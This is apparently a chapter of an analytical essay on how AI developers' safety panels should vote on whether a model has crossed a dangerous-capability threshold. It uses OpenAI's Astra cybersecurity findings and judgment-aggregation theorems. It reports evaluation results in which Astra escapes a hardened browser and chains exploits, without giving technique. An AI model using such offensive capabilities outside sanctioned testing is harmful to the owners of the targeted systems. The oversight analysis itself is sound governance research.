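OpenAI gave both answers about Astra within a month. It announced "cannot rule out" on 7 August 2026, the day after reaching that conclusion from a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. OpenAI published no scores, and it quoted both halves of the "A or B" threshold without saying which was in doubt. Neither half need have been in doubt on its own, because, as the last row of the table shows, a member who gives each half a 4 per cent chance can rule out either one separately but cannot rule out "A or B".

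On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and this time it described its evidence:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known software flaws.
- OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a newer version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
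- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI again listed both halves of the threshold without saying which one Astra had met. Its summary follows the first half (unknown flaws in many well-protected systems), as do comments to reporters by Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The published tests also fit that half best. We can reasonably infer that OpenAI relied on the first half, but the announcement doesn't confirm this.

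OpenAI released the model two days later and repeated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

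OpenAI's experts had seen Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so the two groups probably meant different things by "hardened". A panel member voting on the first half would have to choose between those meanings, then decide whether the systems Astra had broken into amounted to "many". Irregular's evidence on the second half, which concerns planning and carrying out whole attacks, is suggestive. Astra completed nine of ten long attack exercises at least once and succeeded in 59 per cent of its attempts on average. Members could reasonably have disagreed on either half.

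### When caution is worth its price

One reason to ask "Can we rule it out?" is that tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a panel that waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold will tend to get that proof late.

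The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed, *m* the harm from a missed crossing and *f* the harm from a false alarm. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, or when *p* exceeds *f*/(*f* + *m*). If a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff is 5 per cent. Neither company put a number on "cannot rule out" when it announced its decision, so outsiders don't know how cautious either standard was.

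Astra's history supports the cautious question. OpenAI began tightening its controls 25 days before it announced that the model met the threshold. If it had waited for that finding, Astra would have had weaker protection during those weeks. One case can't show how often such caution helps, but the effects of a false alarm like this are at least partly reversible. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 sometimes blocked legitimate questions and needed extra computing power, but the company could remove them later.

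Critics can object that "not ruled out" is too low a bar. Whether a developer can rule out a dangerous capability depends on its tests as well as its model, so poor tests can trigger safeguards for a harmless model. Cautious choices can also compound. In biology, OpenAI gave Astra four tests for the High threshold, and Astra passed three. On one of those it scored 63 per cent against a pass mark of 80, and passed only because OpenAI counted every refusal to answer as correct, which raised the score to 90. OpenAI suspected that two of the three passed tests, including this one, had become too easy to be informative. It then classed the model as High as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

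Still, the companies have not put every strong model over every threshold. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards on Sonnet 4 and ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical treatment in biology and did not reach even the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The standard could distinguish between models, at least in those cases. It is less clear whether it still will in future, since Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing of its AI research threshold.

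The objection that the cautious question obscures what a company found seems stronger. *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (iClarified, 2026) appeared on a news site the day after OpenAI's August statement, although the article's own summary correctly reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a commenter was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it treated as if it had, and therefore whether the company had broken an earlier commitment.

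OpenAI's own wording is inconsistent too. In the overview of its capability findings for Astra, OpenAI says it "determined" that the model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, but in the detailed section it describes Astra as "precautionarily treated as High". Someone who reads only the overview would think OpenAI had established that Astra can help novices create known threats.

A company can easily avoid this blurring by publishing both whether it thinks the model has crossed the threshold and whether it can rule that out, as Anthropic did in 2025. A panel that adopts the cautious question also needs to ask it about the threshold as a whole. If the panel instead asks it about each premise of an AND threshold and derives the verdict from the answers, three independent premises, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true, would trigger the safeguards even though the chance of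 a crossing is only 0.8 per cent.

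## Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

A panel can vote on each premise separately or once on the whole threshold, whether it asks "Has the model crossed?" or "Can we rule it out?" One example is the two-premise reading of OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry. P is the claim that the model helps a novice meaningfully beyond the tools of 2021, and Q is the claim that a novice using it could create a known threat. In this example, member 1 accepts both, member 2 accepts only P and member 3 accepts only Q.

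| Step | Premise-based voting | Conclusion-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| The chair asks | "Is P true?" and "Is Q true?" | "Has the model crossed the threshold?" |
| The chair counts | P: 2 to 1. Q: 2 to 1 | Crossed: 1 to 2 |
| The panel derives | "Crossed", because P and Q both passed | Nothing |
| The minutes record | Positions on P, on Q and on the threshold | A position on the threshold only |

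Dietrich and List define the two procedures this way in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007). Each avoids the contradiction that can arise when a panel votes on both the premises and the conclusion. In premise-based voting, members vote only on the premises, and the panel always ends with a consistent position on every proposition. In conclusion-based voting, they vote only on the conclusion, so the panel ends with no position on the premises. Under these definitions a tie counts as a "no", so a deadlock on a panel with an even number of members counts against a crossing. A developer that wants deadlocks to trigger safeguards has to write that into its rules.

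### Reasons that outsiders can check

OpenAI has promised to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and to publish its reasoning when it deploys a major model. A panel that votes on premises produces much of this reasoning by voting. Its votes also show anyone who disputes the verdict which premises to challenge. A biologist who doubts Q, for example, can run a laboratory study with novices. If the study persuades the panel to reject Q, the panel must also withdraw its verdict of "crossed", because an AND threshold requires both premises.

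Voting on the premises also helps later panels. The two groups that tested Astra's ability to attack "hardened" targets probably meant different things by the word. A panel voting on whether Astra had broken into "many" hardened systems would have had good reason to define "hardened" first, and the next panel could have reused the definition. If the first panel reported only that Astra had crossed the threshold, the next panel would have to start again.

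Pettit also defends voting on premises on political grounds. As Kornhauser and Sager describe the argument, a group may impose a burden on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to claims that require the burden, and only if members had a proper chance to contest those claims. Kornhauser and Sager reply that the wish for groups to reason like a single person can't justify a preference for voting on premises. A person can hope to have both reasons and decisions in order, but when majorities conflict, a panel can put only its reasons or its verdicts in order, depending on which it votes on. A further argument is needed to show why the reasons should come first.

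### Five members with five objections

Premise-based voting can produce a verdict that every member rejects. OpenAI's five criteria for the capabilities it tracks make a good example, because a capability must meet all of them. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, explaining that the risks did not fit the criteria. It mentioned the framework's definition of severe harm but did not go through the criteria one by one. Suppose a panel of five had made the decision, and each member had a different objection:

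| | Criterion the member denies | The member's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Plausible | Deadly persuasion is beyond today's tools, and AI will not change that |
| Member 2 | Measurable | No test closely tracks how far a model could change minds in real life |
| Member 3 | Severe | One can sketch a path to mass deaths, but no realistic scenario follows it |
| Member 4 | New | Propagandists could already do all this in 2021 |
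| Member 5 | Immediate or beyond remedy | The harm would build slowly, and society could respond |

Each member accepts the other four criteria, so every criterion passes by 4 to 1. The criteria "plausible" and "severe" overlap, so members 1 and 3 must read them rather narrowly, but their positions are consistent. Premise-based voting commits OpenAI to tracking persuasion, with thresholds, tests and safeguards, even though all five members think OpenAI should not track it.

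Each criterion would still pass with two members against it, so all five could pass with ten "no" votes in total, and the table has only five. Every member could reject *two* criteria and all five could still pass by 3 to 2. It takes at least three premises for all of them to pass when no member accepts every one, because if there are only two and both pass, at least one member must accept both. Three are enough on any panel with an odd number of members, as long as it has at least three.

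The panel has not clearly made a mistake. Four of the five members reject each objection, and member 4 might reconsider on learning that nobody else thinks propagandists could do this in 2021. If every member deferred in this way, they would all accept the premise-based verdict. But member 4 also learns that the other four oppose tracking persuasion, which looks like support. Which fact should count for more depends on where the doubts came from. If each member examined the criteria separately and found a fault in one, it makes sense to pool their answers criterion by criterion. But if all five began with the sense that persuasion did not belong and then looked for a criterion to justify it, the panel has discarded the one judgment they really shared.

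### When a unanimous panel is safe

Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, worked out when a panel that votes on premises will also accept any conclusion its members all accept. They looked for voting rules under which the panel settles each premise by the votes on that premise alone and accepts everything its members unanimously accept.

Their answer uses a *minimal inconsistent set*, a group of propositions that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. If the connection rule is fixed, P, Q and "not crossed" form such a set, since any two of them can be true together but all three cannot. OpenAI's five criteria and "do not track this capability" form a larger one.

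Majority voting uses the same standard for every premise and for its denial, and an extra vote for a proposition never hurts it. Dietrich and Mongin considered rules with these features that also meet both requirements and always give consistent and complete answers. They proved that if some minimal inconsistent set contains at least three premises or denials of premises, the only such rules are those under which a single member decides all the premises. If no minimal inconsistent set does, other rules are available, including, for thresholds like the ones here, majority voting by an odd number of members.

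A long list of premises is therefore not dangerous in itself. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has three: S (the models could replace the whole research staff), D (progress has doubled) and A (automation plausibly explains much of the doubling). A model crosses if "S or (D and A)". These combinations produce a contradiction:

- S with "not crossed"
- D and A with "not crossed"
- "crossed" with the denials of S and D
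- "crossed" with the denials of S and A

None contains more than two premises, so a panel can vote on S, D and A without reaching a verdict that all its members reject. For example, if everyone thinks the model has not crossed Anthropic's threshold, then everyone rejects S and nobody accepts both D and A, so D and A cannot both win majorities. The same guarantee holds for OpenAI's Critical thresholds, which join two conditions with "or". For Google's automation level, the panel could overrule all its members if it votes on each research team separately and there are three or more teams.

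The guarantee has two weak points. It assumes that members obey the connection rule, which those who vote by a probability cutoff may not do. It also assumes that the panel does not vote on the connection rule itself. Suppose member 1 accepts P and Q but reads the word "enables" in OpenAI's threshold as a third condition, which the model fails. Member 1 then rejects the rule "crossed if and only if P and Q" and joins the others in voting "not crossed":

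| | P | Q | "Crossed if and only if P and Q" | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Panel's vote | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 0 to 3 |

If the panel treats the connection rule as another premise, it must now conclude "crossed" even though all three members reject that verdict. It could avoid this by agreeing on what the threshold means before it considers the model. If member 1 accepted the majority's reading, they would vote "crossed" and the panel would return to its original 1 to 2 split.

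Another way to avoid the problem with an AND threshold is to make each premise harder to accept than to reject. If accepting a premise required every vote, one objection would defeat it, so voting on the premises could never overrule a unanimous "not crossed" verdict. But this rule would miss more crossings.

### One question and no shared reasons

A conclusion-based panel needs only one motion. It doesn't have to agree on how to divide the threshold into premises, or on how a member who denies that progress has doubled should answer a question about the cause of "this doubling". Dietrich and List connect the procedure with the liberal idea that a group should decide what to do and leave its members' reasons private.

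Voting on the conclusion also lets members use knowledge that the premises leave out. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three experts deciding whether a community needs a drastic cut in car emissions, which it does if warming would otherwise be severe and no new technology would prevent it. An expert might be surer about the overall answer than about either claim, perhaps from long experience that is hard to put into words. The overall question is also a question of fact, and Kornhauser and Sager see no general reason to trust people's answers to small factual questions over their answers to large ones. Similarly, a biologist who has watched many novices fail in the laboratory may have a sounder opinion about whether a model crosses OpenAI's threshold than about P and Q.

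Kornhauser and Sager also show that votes can hide how strongly people hold their views. The two cases below illustrate this with P and Q. In both, each member votes for any premise they think is more likely true than not, so the premise votes are identical.

| | Case one: P, Q | Case two: P, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 55%, 55% | 95%, 95% |
| Member 2 | 55%, 5% | 95%, 45% |
| Member 3 | 5%, 55% | 45%, 95% |
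| Average | 38%, 38% | 78%, 78% |
| Premise votes | Both pass, 2 to 1 | Both pass, 2 to 1 |

In case one, the "yes" votes come from people who are barely convinced and the "no" votes from people who are nearly certain. Premise-based voting gives "crossed" even though the panel, on average, thinks each premise is probably false. Member 1 would put the chance of a crossing at only 30 per cent if the premises were independent, and so might well join the others in voting "not crossed". In case two, the doubts are slight and the premise-based verdict looks better. Kornhauser and Sager conclude from a similar pair of cases that a sweeping claim for either procedure is suspect.

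The main drawback of conclusion-based voting is that a verdict of "crossed" may not help with choosing safeguards. OpenAI's process for choosing them starts with the ways in which the harm could come about, assigns safeguards to each, and sets a standard for how well they must work. The Critical threshold for biology and chemistry has one condition about helping experts and another about running laboratory equipment without human help, and meeting either is enough. Suppose member 1 accepts only the condition about experts, member 2 accepts only the one about laboratory equipment, and member 3 accepts neither. The panel votes "crossed" by 2 to 1, even though two of the three members reject each condition.

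OpenAI must now work out what to protect against. If the danger comes from experts using the model, it could vet users, monitor their requests and train the model to refuse dangerous ones. If it comes from a model running a laboratory on its own, restricting the model's permissions and its access to equipment seems more urgent. Asking the panel for its reasons afterwards wouldn't settle this. The panel has decided that the model is dangerous, but a majority rejects each condition, so the panel has no collective view on how the model is dangerous.

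Kornhauser and Sager defend verdicts of this kind in another setting. In their example, a third of a community wants to ease restrictions on abortion for reasons of equality, another third for reasons of personal autonomy, and the rest oppose the change. Neither reason has majority support, but two-thirds of the community thinks the existing law is unjust, and may be surer of that than of any principle behind it. Kornhauser and Sager argue that this shared judgment is itself the community's reason for changing the law. A safety panel could justify its verdict in a similar way, but the argument doesn't help an engineer choose a safeguard.

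A developer can avoid the problem by guarding against every condition in the threshold. When OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its summary of what the model could do matched the first condition, and it gave no separate finding on the second. But it also said that its safeguards had to stop malicious users both from building exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. That covers both conditions, so the lack of a finding on the second didn't leave users less protected. This approach works when a developer can accept the burden of all the safeguards, but some of them may protect against something the model can't do. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

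A simpler remedy is to have each member write down which conditions they accept, without using those answers to decide the verdict. The company would then learn that its panel of three had two different fears, which is more useful than knowing only that the panel voted "crossed" by 2 to 1.

### How the wording of the ballot can decide the verdict

Premise-based voting can mean several different procedures, because someone has to choose the premises. In the panel that split over Anthropic's threshold, nobody accepted S, member 1 accepted D and A, member 2 accepted only D, and member 3 accepted only A. Separate votes on D and A each pass by 2 to 1 and give "crossed", but a single vote on "D and A" fails by 1 to 2 and gives "not crossed". The members' opinions are the same in both cases, and both ballots are consistent with Anthropic's text.

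Other ballots are also faithful. "S or (D and A)" is logically equivalent to "(S or D) and (S or A)", so a panel could take "S or D" and "S or A" as its two premises. The table shows the results of this ballot and three others for two panels. The first is the panel just described. On the second, member 1 accepts only S, member 2 accepts only D and A, and member 3 accepts none of the three.

| What the panel votes on | First panel | Second panel |
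|---|---|---|
| S, D and A separately | Crossed | Not crossed |
| S, and "D and A" | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| "S or D", and "S or A" | Crossed | Crossed |
| The whole threshold | Not crossed | Crossed |

Each of the four ballots gives a different pair of verdicts. By choosing the ballot, a chair who knew the members' opinions could get either verdict from either panel without misstating the threshold.

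The effects are predictable, for the same reason that the two procedures conflict in only one direction on a simple AND or OR threshold. Splitting an AND into separate questions can change the result only from "not crossed" to "crossed", and splitting an OR can change it only the other way. A chair who wanted more findings of "crossed" would split every AND and keep every OR together. If the chair joins all the premises into a single question, premise-based voting becomes conclusion-based voting.

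The theory gives little help in choosing what to vote on. Dietrich and Mongin allow any set of propositions to serve as the premises, as long as it also contains their denials. Kornhauser and Sager note that courts can usually use legal doctrine to identify the issues that decide a case, while a legislature may vote on a whole proposal or a narrow part of it for largely arbitrary procedural reasons. They also consider the idea that a group's real reasons are the claims its members are most firmly committed to, wherever those claims appear in the argument. This doesn't reliably favour voting on premises, because members may be most committed to the conclusion.

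AI safety frameworks fall between the court and the legislature. They contain written conditions, but a condition such as OpenAI's first for Critical cybersecurity can still be treated as one premise or four. A developer could publish its list of premises before testing a model, so that nobody could choose the list to suit the votes, though the list might still be poor.

### Why a member might misreport a premise

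So far we have assumed that every member votes honestly. Dietrich and List asked when members benefit from doing so. They distinguish the *opportunity* to gain from a false vote, which depends only on the procedure, from the *incentive* to use that opportunity, which also depends on what the member wants.

They begin with people they call outcome-oriented, who care only that the group's verdict matches their own. Suppose all three members of the P and Q panel are like this. Member 3, who accepts Q but not P, wants the panel to find "not crossed". If everyone votes honestly on the premises, both pass and the panel finds "crossed". Member 3 can't defeat P, because members 1 and 2 both support it, but can defeat Q, which has only two supporters including member 3. So member 3 can get the desired verdict by voting "no" on Q despite believing it is true.

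| How the members vote on the premises | P | Q | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honestly | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Crossed |
| Member 3 votes "no" on Q | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1 to 2 | Not crossed |
| Members 2 and 3 vote "no" on both | No, 1 to 2 | No, 1 to 2 | Not crossed |

Member 2 could do the same by voting "no" on P. For both members, rejecting both premises never gives a worse verdict than voting honestly, however the others vote, and sometimes gives a better one. Member 1 wants the verdict to be "crossed" and has no reason to misreport.

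When the panel votes only on the conclusion, members like this gain nothing by voting falsely. Member 3 honestly votes "not crossed", and switching to "crossed" could only help produce the verdict they oppose.

The last row of the table has the same verdict as an honest vote on the conclusion. Dietrich and List proved that, for any AND or OR threshold, premise-based and conclusion-based voting give the same result if members care only about the verdict and each uses the strategy that serves them best. Members who want "crossed" vote yes on every premise and those who want "not crossed" vote no on every premise, so each premise vote becomes a vote on the conclusion. The argument also seems to extend to Anthropic's mixed threshold, since a "yes" on S, D or A can never turn "crossed" into "not crossed".

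False votes would even give the panel that unanimously opposed tracking persuasion the result it wanted, because all five members would reject all five criteria. But they would also make the record unreliable, and the record was the best argument for voting on premises. The minutes of the P and Q panel would record that the model offers no meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021, although two of the three members think it does. A later panel that relied on this finding would be worse off than one that had no finding.

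None of this follows for members who want the group's answers on the premises to match their own, whom Dietrich and List call reason-oriented. A member might care about those answers because they set precedents for later models. Such a member can't gain by misreporting, because a false vote on Q can only move the panel's answer on Q away from what the member believes, and it has no effect on P. Advocates of deliberation often expect people to behave like this, while economists more often expect them to care about outcomes. Dietrich and List treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Signed written votes would probably discourage misreporting, since member 3 would have to defend a false answer on Q to colleagues who had read the same test results.

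The advantage of conclusion-based voting holds only for people who want the panel to reach the verdict they believe to be true. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who accepts that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because a "yes" would raise taxes. Similarly, an employee of an AI company might believe that a model has crossed a threshold but vote "not crossed" to keep its release on schedule, and neither procedure prevents this.

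Dietrich and List proved that for AND and OR thresholds, under a few mild conditions, any rule that removes every opportunity for false votes and always gives consistent, complete answers must let one member decide everything.

### Voting on which method to use

In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither method is always better, and that a court should not let an unconsidered choice between them decide a case. They proposed a *metavote*. When the two methods would lead to different results, the judges discuss which one suits the case, vote on that, and then apply the winner. They suggested that the judges consider:

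- whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more
- whether the issues are independent of each other
- how serious the consequences of the outcome are
- how the choice affects the management of the courts below and of the court itself

Kornhauser and Sager still preferred this to any blanket rule when they returned to the subject in 2004.

A threshold panel could use much the same list. It would have good reason to vote on the premises if the safeguards depended on which condition the model had met, and good reason not to if one premise presupposed another, as A presupposes D in Anthropic's threshold. It would also need to collect votes on both the premises and the conclusion, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether the two procedures gave different answers.

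The weakness of the metavote is that by the time members know the methods conflict, they also know which verdict each method gives. In the P and Q panel, premise-based voting gives "crossed" and conclusion-based voting gives "not crossed". Members 2 and 3 want "not crossed", so if that is all they care about, they will choose conclusion-based voting by 2 to 1. In every such conflict, the side with a majority on the conclusion can also win the vote on method. The metavote can lead to a different verdict from conclusion-based voting only if some members are willing to choose a method that defeats their own verdict.

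The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a US appeals case in which Judge Ambro thought the plaintiff had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue. The other judges disagreed, so Ambro treated the point as settled, considered the remaining issue and voted for the plaintiff. He acknowledged the "voting paradox" and explained at length why the court should vote issue by issue.

A panel could instead choose its method before anyone has tested the model, when members would not yet know which method favoured their own verdict. They would still know that a panel voting on the premises finds an AND threshold crossed more often, and an OR threshold less often, than a panel voting on the conclusion. They would therefore be voting partly on how cautious to be.

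## Why no voting rule meets every reasonable condition

Premise-based voting can overrule a unanimous panel, and conclusion-based voting leaves the panel with no position on the premises. List and Pettit's 2002 theorem applies to every other rule a developer might try in order to avoid both faults, such as requiring two-thirds of the votes or giving the chair more power.

### Five conditions and a short proof

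In this theory, a voting rule is any procedure that takes one ballot from each member and returns the panel's positions. Each ballot answers every question on the agenda. For OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry, the agenda is P (meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021), Q (a novice could create a known threat), T (the model has crossed the threshold) and the denials of all three. Everyone accepts the connection rule, "T if and only if P and Q".

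List and Pettit looked for a rule that meets these conditions:

| Condition | In words | Precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members may hold any consistent set of verdicts | The rule returns a result for every combination of consistent, complete ballots |
| Collective rationality | The panel doesn't contradict itself or leave a question open | The panel's positions are always consistent and complete |
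| Anonymity | Members count equally | If members swap ballots, the result stays the same |
| Independence | Only the votes on a proposition decide it | If the same members accept *x* on two occasions, the panel accepts *x* on both or on neither |
| Neutrality | All propositions get the same treatment | If the members who accept *x* on one occasion are the ones who accept *y* on another, the panel accepts *x* on the first occasion if and only if it accepts *y* on the second |

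List and Pettit treated the last two as a single condition, *systematicity*. Combined with anonymity, it requires the panel to give the same verdict on any two propositions that have equally many supporters. Majority voting, a two-thirds quota, and even a rule that accepts whatever a minority supports all meet this requirement.

The theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions on an agenda like this one. List states the theorem for both "and" and "or", so it also covers OR thresholds.

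The proof needs only the three ballots from the original example. Member 1 accepts P, Q and T. Member 2 accepts P but rejects Q and T, and member 3 accepts Q but rejects P and T.

1. P has two supporters, Q has two, and "not T" has two.
2. The panel must therefore accept all three of these or none of them.
3. If it accepts all three, it holds that both premises are true and that the model has not crossed, which breaks the connection rule.
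4. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "not P", "not Q" and T. It then holds that the model has crossed although both premises are false, which also breaks the connection rule.

These steps work for any quota. They extend to larger panels with an odd number of members if we add pairs in which one member accepts P, Q and T and the other rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to "not T", so the three still have equal support. If the panel has an even number of members, half can accept T and half reject it. T and "not T" then have equal support, so the panel must accept both or neither.

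### When majority voting is safe

Majority voting meets every condition except consistency, and on some agendas it meets that one too. This depends on the agenda's minimal inconsistent sets of propositions, or *minimal contradictions*, which become consistent if you remove any one proposition. With an odd number of voters, majority voting is always consistent if and only if no minimal contradiction contains more than two propositions.

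Any two majorities of the same panel share at least one person. If majorities accepted both halves of a two-member contradiction, that person would have accepted both too, and their ballot would be inconsistent. But majorities can accept every member of a contradiction that has three or more. Suppose each third of the panel rejects a different member and accepts all the others. Each ballot is consistent, because rejecting one member is enough to remove the contradiction, yet every member passes with at least two-thirds of the votes.

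The AND threshold fails this test because the contradiction {P, Q, not T} has three members. OpenAI's Critical thresholds fail because accepting "crossed" while denying both conditions is also a contradiction with three members. The condition that protects a unanimous panel from being overruled under premise-based voting is easier to meet, since it counts only the premises in each contradiction.

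A panel can safely vote by majority on each level of a capability, as long as it doesn't also vote on separate conditions within a level. Suppose a developer describes four levels, and a model can reach each level only by reaching the one below. The only minimal contradictions are pairs, such as "has reached level 3" and "has not reached level 2", so majority verdicts on the levels stay consistent. If three members place a model at levels 1, 2 and 4, majorities find that it has reached levels 1 and 2 but not 3 or 4, which is the middle member's opinion.

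### When only a dictator is left

Neutrality is the easiest of the five conditions to doubt. A missed crossing may do far more harm than a false alarm, so a panel could reasonably make "crossed" easier to accept than "not crossed". Mongin calls systematicity questionable and finds independence easier to defend.

A stronger theorem drops neutrality and replaces anonymity with the much weaker condition that the panel has no dictator, meaning a member whose ballot becomes the panel's result however the others vote. (A persuasive member whom the others usually follow is not a dictator, because the others could still change the result by voting differently.) The theorem keeps universal domain, collective rationality and independence, and adds *unanimity*, which requires the panel to accept anything that all its members accept.

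Dietrich and List (2005, *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*) and Dokow and Holzman (2010, *Aggregation of binary evaluations*) independently proved that only a dictatorship meets these conditions when the agenda is sufficiently interlinked. This means the agenda has two properties, *path-connectedness* and *even-number negation*. Dokow and Holzman also proved that if an agenda lacks one or both properties, some non-dictatorial rule meets the conditions for any panel of three or more.

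An agenda is path-connected if a chain of inferences leads from every answer to every other answer, where an *answer* is a proposition or its denial. One answer leads to another in a single step if accepting the first forces you to accept the second, perhaps with the help of other answers that don't settle the matter by themselves. For example, P leads to T with the help of Q, because anyone who accepts both P and Q must accept T.

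The AND threshold is not path-connected. A step can lead from a "yes" to a "no", since anyone who rejects T and accepts P must reject Q. But no step leads from a "no" to a "yes", because rejecting something never forces you to accept P, Q or T. The stronger theorem therefore does not apply to an AND threshold, and a rule that makes "yes" harder to obtain than "no" can work for it. Dokow and Holzman note that the theorem also does not apply to any other threshold with two independent premises and one conclusion, whatever rule connects them. They suggest that this may be why List and Pettit used stronger conditions.

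A panel can easily lose this escape. Mongin shows that the agenda becomes path-connected if the panel also votes on the connection rule, as it might if members disagreed about the word "enables" in OpenAI's text. Dokow and Holzman give another case, in which a panel judges both "P and Q" and "P or Q". A developer could create that agenda by requiring moderate safeguards when a model has either of two abilities and strict ones when it has both.

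An agenda has even-number negation if you can take one of its minimal contradictions, reverse an even number of the answers in it, and get a consistent set. In {P, Q, not T}, reversing P and Q gives "not P", "not Q" and "not T", which can all be true. Most agendas have this property, and the exceptions are those in which every logical link is about whether some number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

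On an agenda of that kind, a panel can use a *parity rule*, which accepts any proposition with an odd number of supporters. Suppose a model crossed the threshold (T) if and only if P and Q were both true or both false. Each of the three ballots from the proof would still be consistent. The parity rule would reject P and Q, which have two supporters each, and accept T, which has one. This result is consistent because P and Q are both judged false, but it would be a contradiction if the threshold required both to be true. Nobody would want a parity rule, though, because a second vote for T would have defeated it. As List notes, if extra support may never hurt a proposition, path-connectedness alone is enough to leave only dictatorships.

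Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, the best-known result about voting, follows from this one. Arrow showed that under similar conditions only a dictatorship can combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Dietrich and List derive the version without ties by treating a ranking as a set of yes-or-no judgments about which of two options is better. The judgments "*a* is better than *b*", "*b* is better than *c*" and "*c* is better than *a*" form a minimal contradiction with three members.

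Asking a panel only what may be true or must be true doesn't always avoid the problem. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, found that even when every proposition on the agenda has this form, dictatorship can still be the only rule that meets the conditions, if independence is replaced with a slightly stronger condition. Their agendas are artificial, built by repeatedly applying "must" and "may" to a single claim, so the result doesn't show that every panel asking "Can we rule it out?" is limited to dictatorship.

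### Anthropic's mixed threshold

The connection rule for Anthropic's threshold is "T if and only if S or (D and A)", where S means that the models could replace the whole research staff, D that progress has doubled, and A that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. If D and A are independent, the minimal contradictions are {S, not T}, {D, A, not T}, {T, not S, not D} and {T, not S, not A}. Three of these have more than two members, so majority voting on all four propositions can be inconsistent. The contradictions also show whether the agenda is path-connected. If you accept every answer in a contradiction except one, you must deny that one. Any two answers in the same contradiction therefore give a step from one to the denial of the other.

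| Step | Given that | Contradiction used |
|---|---|---|
| S leads to T | (nothing further) | {S, not T} |
| T leads to A | not S | {T, not S, not A} |
| A leads to not D | not T | {D, A, not T} |
| not D leads to not T | not S | {T, not S, not D} |
| not T leads to not S | (nothing further) | {S, not T} |
| not S leads to D | T | {T, not S, not D} |
| D leads to not A | not T | {D, A, not T} |
| not A leads to S | T | {T, not S, not A} |

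The last step returns to the start, and the loop passes through all eight answers on the agenda, so the agenda is path-connected. A closed loop needs steps from "yes" to "no", which the "and" in the connection rule allows, and steps from "no" to "yes", which the "or" allows.

The agenda also has even-number negation. Negating D and A in {D, A, not T} gives "not D", "not A" and "not T", which can all be true together. The dictatorship theorem therefore applies.

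A short proof for this threshold shows how the conditions lead to a dictator. A group of members is *decisive* for an answer if the panel accepts that answer whenever they accept it and everyone else rejects it. Independence ensures that this doesn't depend on how anyone votes on other propositions.

1. **A group that is decisive for one answer is decisive for all eight.** Take a group that is decisive for A. Let its members accept A and reject D, let everyone else do the opposite, and let the whole panel reject S and T. The panel rejects T by unanimity and accepts A because the group is decisive, so it must reject D. The group is therefore decisive for "not D" as well. The same argument works for every step in the loop.
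2. **The members common to two decisive groups are also decisive.** Let everyone reject S, let one group accept D and let the other accept A. Only people in both groups accept T. The panel accepts D and A, so it must accept T.
3. **For any group, either that group or the rest of the panel is decisive, but not both.** If the group accepts T and everyone else rejects it, the panel has to side with one of them.
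4. **One member is in every decisive group.** By step 2, the members common to all the decisive groups are themselves a decisive group. It can't be empty, because the panel never accepts what everyone rejects. Suppose it had two or more members, and pick one. By step 3, either that person alone or everyone else is decisive. Neither of those contains all the common members, which is impossible, so there is only one common member.

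Any group that contains this member must be decisive, since otherwise the rest of the panel would be decisive without them. The panel therefore always agrees with this member, which makes that member a dictator.

The proof breaks down if A presupposes D, so that nobody can accept A and reject D. The connection rule then reduces to "S or A", and the minimal contradictions change:

- {S, not T}
- {A, not T}
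- {A, not D}
- {T, not S, not A}
- {T, not S, not D}

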